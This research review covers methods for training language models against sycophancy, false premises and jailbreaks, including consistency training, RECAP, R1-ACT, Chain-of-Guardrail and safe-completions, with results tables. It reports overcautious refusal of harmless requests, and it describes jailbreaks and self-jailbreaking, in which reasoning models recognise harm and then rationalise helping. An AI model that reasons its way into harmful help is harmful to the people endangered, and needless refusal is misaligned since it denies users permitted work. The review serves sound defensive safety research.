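Training a model for accuracy can also conflict with training it for safety. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) describes a trade-off between truthfulness and refusing harmful requests. The paper proposes separating the internal features involved in refusing from those involved in making things up, and protecting the refusal features during fine-tuning. Even training on harmless material can weaken refusals. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that fine-tuning a Qwen model on mathematical reasoning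 made it significantly more likely to comply with harmful requests. A developer who adds premise training therefore needs to measure its effect on refusals, since it could strengthen or weaken them.

Confidence shaping doesn't fill the gap, because its safety test measured whether models mentioned misleading hints, not whether they refused harmful requests.

Researchers could test this directly with fairly modest resources. They could train one copy of a model on questions with false premises and questions with true ones, and another copy on the same number of ordinary questions. Both copies would then receive three kinds of request: harmful ones with true premises, harmful ones supported by false claims, and harmless ones that look similar. The second copy is necessary because any fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses. The harmless requests would show whether the model had started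 to refuse more requests of every kind. Chen and colleagues' models, which rejected some genuine safety warnings after training, might look safer only because they refuse more often.

### Training for consistency

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat both problems as a lack of consistency. Models often respond well to a plain prompt but badly to the same prompt with a misleading addition. Consistency training teaches them to ignore the addition:

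1. Take a plain prompt that the model handles well, such as an exam question or a harmful request that it refuses.
2. Make a longer version with a misleading addition. For the exam question, the user says that they prefer a wrong answer. For the harmful request, the addition is a jailbreak.
3. Train the model to respond to the longer prompt as it responds to the plain one.

The researchers compared two ways of doing the last step. One matches outputs by using supervised fine-tuning to train the model to give the longer prompt the same answer it gave to the plain prompt.

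The other matches activations, the numbers that a model computes at each of its successive layers as it reads a prompt. The two prompts end with the same text, so the researchers can compare the activations for each token of that text. Training reduces the average, over all layers and shared tokens, of

‖*h*(longer prompt) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(plain prompt)‖²

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer and token, and *h*<sub>0</sub> is the corresponding list from the model before training. The expression is zero if the model processes the shared text as though the addition were not there. This version trains only on prompts and needs no example answers.

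Before training, the researchers tested whether matching activations could work. They copied the activations from plain exam questions into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read longer versions of those questions. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

In the main experiments, the researchers trained separate copies of each model on sycophancy and on jailbreaks. They trained the jailbreak copies only on requests that the model refused when stated plainly but answered when disguised. The table shows the results of matching outputs. The figures for jailbreaks and harmless requests are each an average of two tests.

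| Model | Wrong suggestions resisted | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% → 62% | 47% → 9% | 83% → 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% → 80% | 58% → 10% | 84% → 81% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% → 74% | 70% → 27% | 94% → 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% → 80% | 66% → 15% | 95% → 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% → 89% | 58% → 6% | 94% → 76% |

Matching outputs greatly reduced successful jailbreaks in all five models. The share of harmless requests answered fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points in the four Gemma models, but by 18 points in Gemini. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this drop to their choice of training settings, since some other settings gave smaller safety gains with fewer needless refusals. They also left out the harmless examples that developers normally mix in, and they expect that adding them would help. FalseQA's results support this: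 a small number of ordinary science questions nearly eliminated false alarms.

The test probably exaggerates the cost for ordinary users. It contains only 191 harmless requests, all of which look harmful on the surface.

Matching activations worked about as well against sycophancy but stopped fewer jailbreaks. For Gemini, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell only from 58% to 38%. However, this method caused fewer needless refusals. Gemini still answered 88% of the harmless requests, and the Gemma models' answer rates stayed within about two percentage points of their original levels.

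A method that protects against jailbreaks can make sycophancy worse. The researchers also tried direct preference optimization, with the model's response to the plain prompt as the preferred one. It protected Gemini against jailbreaks about as well as matching outputs did, but it lowered the share of wrong suggestions that Gemini resisted from 86% to 73%.

An advantage of consistency training is that the model generates its own example answers, so they are never out of date. Fine-tuning Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo to reduce sycophancy lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 90% to 66%. After training on its own answers instead, it scored 89%.

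But the users' suggestions were wrong in both training and testing, so a model could get full marks by ignoring every suggestion instead of checking it. Such a model would also ignore valid corrections. Basta and colleagues' instruction to change answers only for good reason had a similar drawback. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much.

The method is also hard to apply to false premises, because it needs a plain version of the prompt. A user's preferred answer is easy to delete from an exam question. But if someone asks when Zuckerberg started Google, deleting the false premise leaves no question to answer. The experiments therefore support using the same method against sycophancy and jailbreaks, but not yet against false premises.

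### Does training on one problem help with the other?

Irpan and colleagues did not test the sycophancy-trained models on jailbreaks, or the jailbreak-trained models on sycophancy. Gautam, Shah and colleagues ran these tests with Gemma 3 27B in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (June 2026).

Jailbreak training reduced sycophancy, although it contained no examples of sycophancy. A measure of how strongly wrong suggestions sway the model, set to 1 before training, fell to 0.42. Training on sycophancy itself reduced the measure to 0.04.

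The evidence is mixed on the other direction, whether sycophancy training protects against harmful requests. This direction matters most here because a user's wrong suggestion resembles a false premise more than a jailbreak does. Sycophancy training barely changed the model's score on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, from 0.49 to 0.47. But jailbreak training barely changed it either (0.51), so this test was unlikely to reveal any transfer. The scores are also hard to interpret because the main text describes a rise to 0.87 in another version of the model as more successful attacks, while an appendix describes the same figures as more refusals.

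A second test was more encouraging. One kind of attack increased the model's compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points before training and by 34 points after either sycophancy or jailbreak training. This is the best available sign that training a model to handle mistaken users can also help it resist malicious ones.

The evidence that this training protects against misuse is still weak. Unrelated training, meant to keep the model calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers, also lowered the figure, to 40 points, so much of the improvement might come from any extra training of this type. The results also come from only one model. The sycophancy training matched activations while the jailbreak training matched outputs, so differences between their results could be due to the method.

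Gautam and colleagues suggest that training transfers when two problems require the same correction and can backfire when they require opposite ones. If so, premise training would help most with harmful requests that the model should simply reject. It could do harm if it taught the model to correct a mistake and then keep helping, which is usually the best response to an honest user.

### Recovering from bad reasoning

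Reasoning models tend to continue in the direction their reasoning starts. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made four models continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning about harmful requests. The average share of safe replies fell from 58% to 37%.

Their training method, RECAP, has the model practise on this weakness. For about half of the safety-related training requests, the researchers insert a deliberately wrong beginning to the model's reasoning. For harmful requests, this beginning comes from a model with weak safeguards and leads towards helping, while for harmless requests it comes from an overcautious model and leads towards refusing. The model being trained then continues the reasoning and writes a reply.

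Reinforcement learning scores the reply, so the model gets a high reward only if it abandons the bad start. Because training adjusts only the model's own continuation, the model never learns to write the bad start.

The researchers trained two models on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that are easy to refuse by mistake, and 3,000 math problems. For comparison, they gave the same requests to copies of the models without inserting any reasoning. The first two result columns show the share of replies that were safe, and the last shows a helpfulness score out of 100.

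| Model | Training | Plain harmful requests | Disguised harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | None | 57.8% | 24.4% | 90.4 |
| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8% | 72.9% | 78.0 |
| | RECAP | 99.7% | 88.8% | 91.9 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | None | 68.7% | 34.4% | 96.0 |
| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 77.6% | 96.8 |
| | RECAP | 99.0% | 91.7% | 96.8 |

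Ordinary reinforcement learning already made the models safe on nearly all plain requests, so RECAP's flawed reasoning added little there. It helped most on disguised requests, where it raised safety by 14 to 16 points. It also kept the Llama model from over-correcting: helpfulness on harmless requests fell by 12 points with ordinary training but rose slightly with RECAP. Neither model got worse at mathematics.

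The benefit depends on the inserted reasoning being flawed. When the researchers inserted sound reasoning instead, the Llama model became less safe than with no insertion, probably because it could earn the reward by following the text it was given. Inserting flawed reasoning into every harmful request also worked less well than inserting it into half of them, because the model never practised starting its own reasoning well.

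Peng and colleagues also tested the Llama model on five attacks that were not in its training. It gave safe replies 79% to 88% of the time, compared with 52% to 71% after ordinary reinforcement learning. This is a large improvement, but a user who tried several of these attacks would still have a good chance of success.

RECAP resembles premise training because the model starts from an error and has to reject it. But the error is in the model's own reasoning rather than the user's question, and it concerns whether to help rather than a fact. Peng and colleagues did not insert flawed reasoning into the mathematics problems and left that for future work.

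The design could suit premise checking well because it penalises both accepting a false premise and objecting needlessly to a sound question. The model's reasoning could begin with either error, and the model would have to overcome it.

### Judging harm before answering

Reasoning models often recognise a harmful request when asked directly whether it is harmful, much as they recognise a false premise. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *R1-ACT* with 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. Reasoning models were about as good as ordinary models at telling them apart, but they still helped with most of the harmful ones. Telling the models to judge each request before responding reduced one model's compliance with harmful requests from 80% to 55%.

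R1-ACT makes this judgement a fixed part of the model's reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to restate the request, decide in one sentence whether it is harmful, and then either stop or work out an answer. The training uses just 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The table shows how often the models complied with requests before and after training. The harmless requests were chosen because they look harmful.

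| Model size (parameters) | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% → 10% | 99% → 47% |
| 7 billion | 79% → 17% | 100% → 70% |
| 8 billion | 79% → 10% | 100% → 88% |
| 14 billion | 75% → 11% | 98% → 84% |

In and colleagues describe this as a strong balance between safety and avoiding needless refusals. That description is reasonable for the two larger models, but the smallest one refused more than half of the harmless requests.

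Their other experiments with the 8-billion-parameter model show how much the harmless examples matter. After training only on refusals, without the written judgement, the model complied with 65% of harmless requests. Adding the judgement cut this to 25%, so asking the model to look for harm made it see harm in most harmless requests. Gemini similarly saw too many false assumptions when Wang and colleagues asked it whether a question contained one. When In and colleagues added the 100 harmless examples, compliance with harmless requests rose to 88%, while compliance with harmful ones rose only from 8% to 10%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, compliance with harmless requests rose less, from 22% to 70%, and compliance with harmful ones rose more, from 4% to 17%.

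Some of the remaining failures involve false premises. One request, from a standard collection of harmful requests, asked the 7-billion-parameter model to explain why Donald Trump unanimously won the 2020 US presidential election. The model judged the request harmless and began to answer. A premise check could have caught what the harm judgement missed, because Trump lost that election.

This training would not have helped with another failure, in which a user asked how to make a toxic gas "purely for educational purposes". The model accepted the stated purpose, which it had no way to verify. It also refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a program.

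### Recognising harm and helping anyway

Recognising that a request is harmful doesn't prevent misuse if the model then reasons its way into helping. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this self-jailbreak in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They gave reasoning models 2,000 requests from a jailbreak collection and used another model to check whether the reasoning had identified a risk. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had recognised the harm before helping. For DeepSeek R1, the share was 94%.

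In 57% to 59% of these cases, depending on the model, it reasoned that adding a warning would make the answer acceptable. In another 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent, for example by suggesting that someone asking about bombs might be a student. The user doesn't have to lie to get this second result, because the model makes up the unverifiable claim itself. Reasoning models do something similar when they detect that a problem lacks a number and then make one up.

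These figures might overstate how well the models recognise harm, because a model may mention risks out of habit. Such a model would mention them for harmless requests too, just as some models express doubt about sound questions. Internal measurements in *Self-Jailbreaking* provide some separate evidence that the mathematics-trained model recognised harm. As it reasoned about one harmful request, a signal associated with perceived harm started strong, then weakened as a signal associated with compliance grew.

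Mao and colleagues' remedy, Chain-of-Guardrail, corrects the reasoning at the point where it goes wrong. It has two versions. One keeps the passage where the model recognises the risk and rewrites what follows so that it leads to a safe reply. The other keeps the flawed reasoning, adds a passage where the model reconsiders it, and trains the model only on that passage and the final reply.

The rewriting version reduced Qwen3-32B's average rate of harmful replies across five tests from 40% to 6%. The model's average score on difficult science, mathematics and programming questions fell slightly, from 85.8% to 84.9%. The version that reconsiders the reasoning reduced harmful replies to 10% and scored 83.6% on those questions.

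It was important not to train the model to write the flawed passage. When the researchers included that passage in what an 8-billion-parameter model learned to write, its rate of harmful replies on the jailbreak collection was 22%, compared with 8% when they left it out. The same precaution would make sense in premise training. A model can learn from seeing a false premise accepted and then corrected, but it shouldn't be trained to accept the premise itself.

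It is less clear how often this training makes models refuse harmless requests. All 15,000 requests that Mao and colleagues collected for training were harmful, and the main results include no test of needless refusals. The reasoning scores are no substitute, because a model can solve mathematics problems perfectly and still refuse innocent questions about medicines or crime. R1-ACT's results suggest that training without harmless examples could cause many needless refusals.

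### Judging the answer instead of the user

A developer can avoid relying on the user's story by judging what an answer would enable. OpenAI describes this approach in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). During reinforcement learning, unsafe replies lose reward in proportion to how serious the harm could be. Safe replies gain reward for being helpful, whether they answer directly or offer a safe alternative. The model can therefore give a partial answer instead of choosing between full help and refusal.

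Someone who asks about overdoses of a common painkiller, for instance, might be a worried parent or might want to hurt someone. A model could tell anyone the safe maximum dose, the warning signs and how to get emergency help, while leaving out details mainly useful for causing harm. A user who falsely claimed to be a nurse would then get no extra information.

OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with o3, an earlier reasoning model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, its failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. These are different models, so the comparison alone can't isolate the effect of the training, but OpenAI reports similar results from controlled experiments.

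Stated intent can still be useful. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on sets of three requests for roughly the same task, one harmless, one ambiguous and one malicious, and measures whether they adjust the amount and kind of help. A model should give less help to a user who states a harmful purpose. But if it gives much more help to anyone who states a harmless one, a deceptive user can get that help by lying. Models could therefore limit how much an unverified harmless purpose increases the help they give.

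Judging the answer works less well when whether an action is harmful depends on who requests it, as with changing the email address on an account. The model, or the company running it, then still has to verify who is asking.
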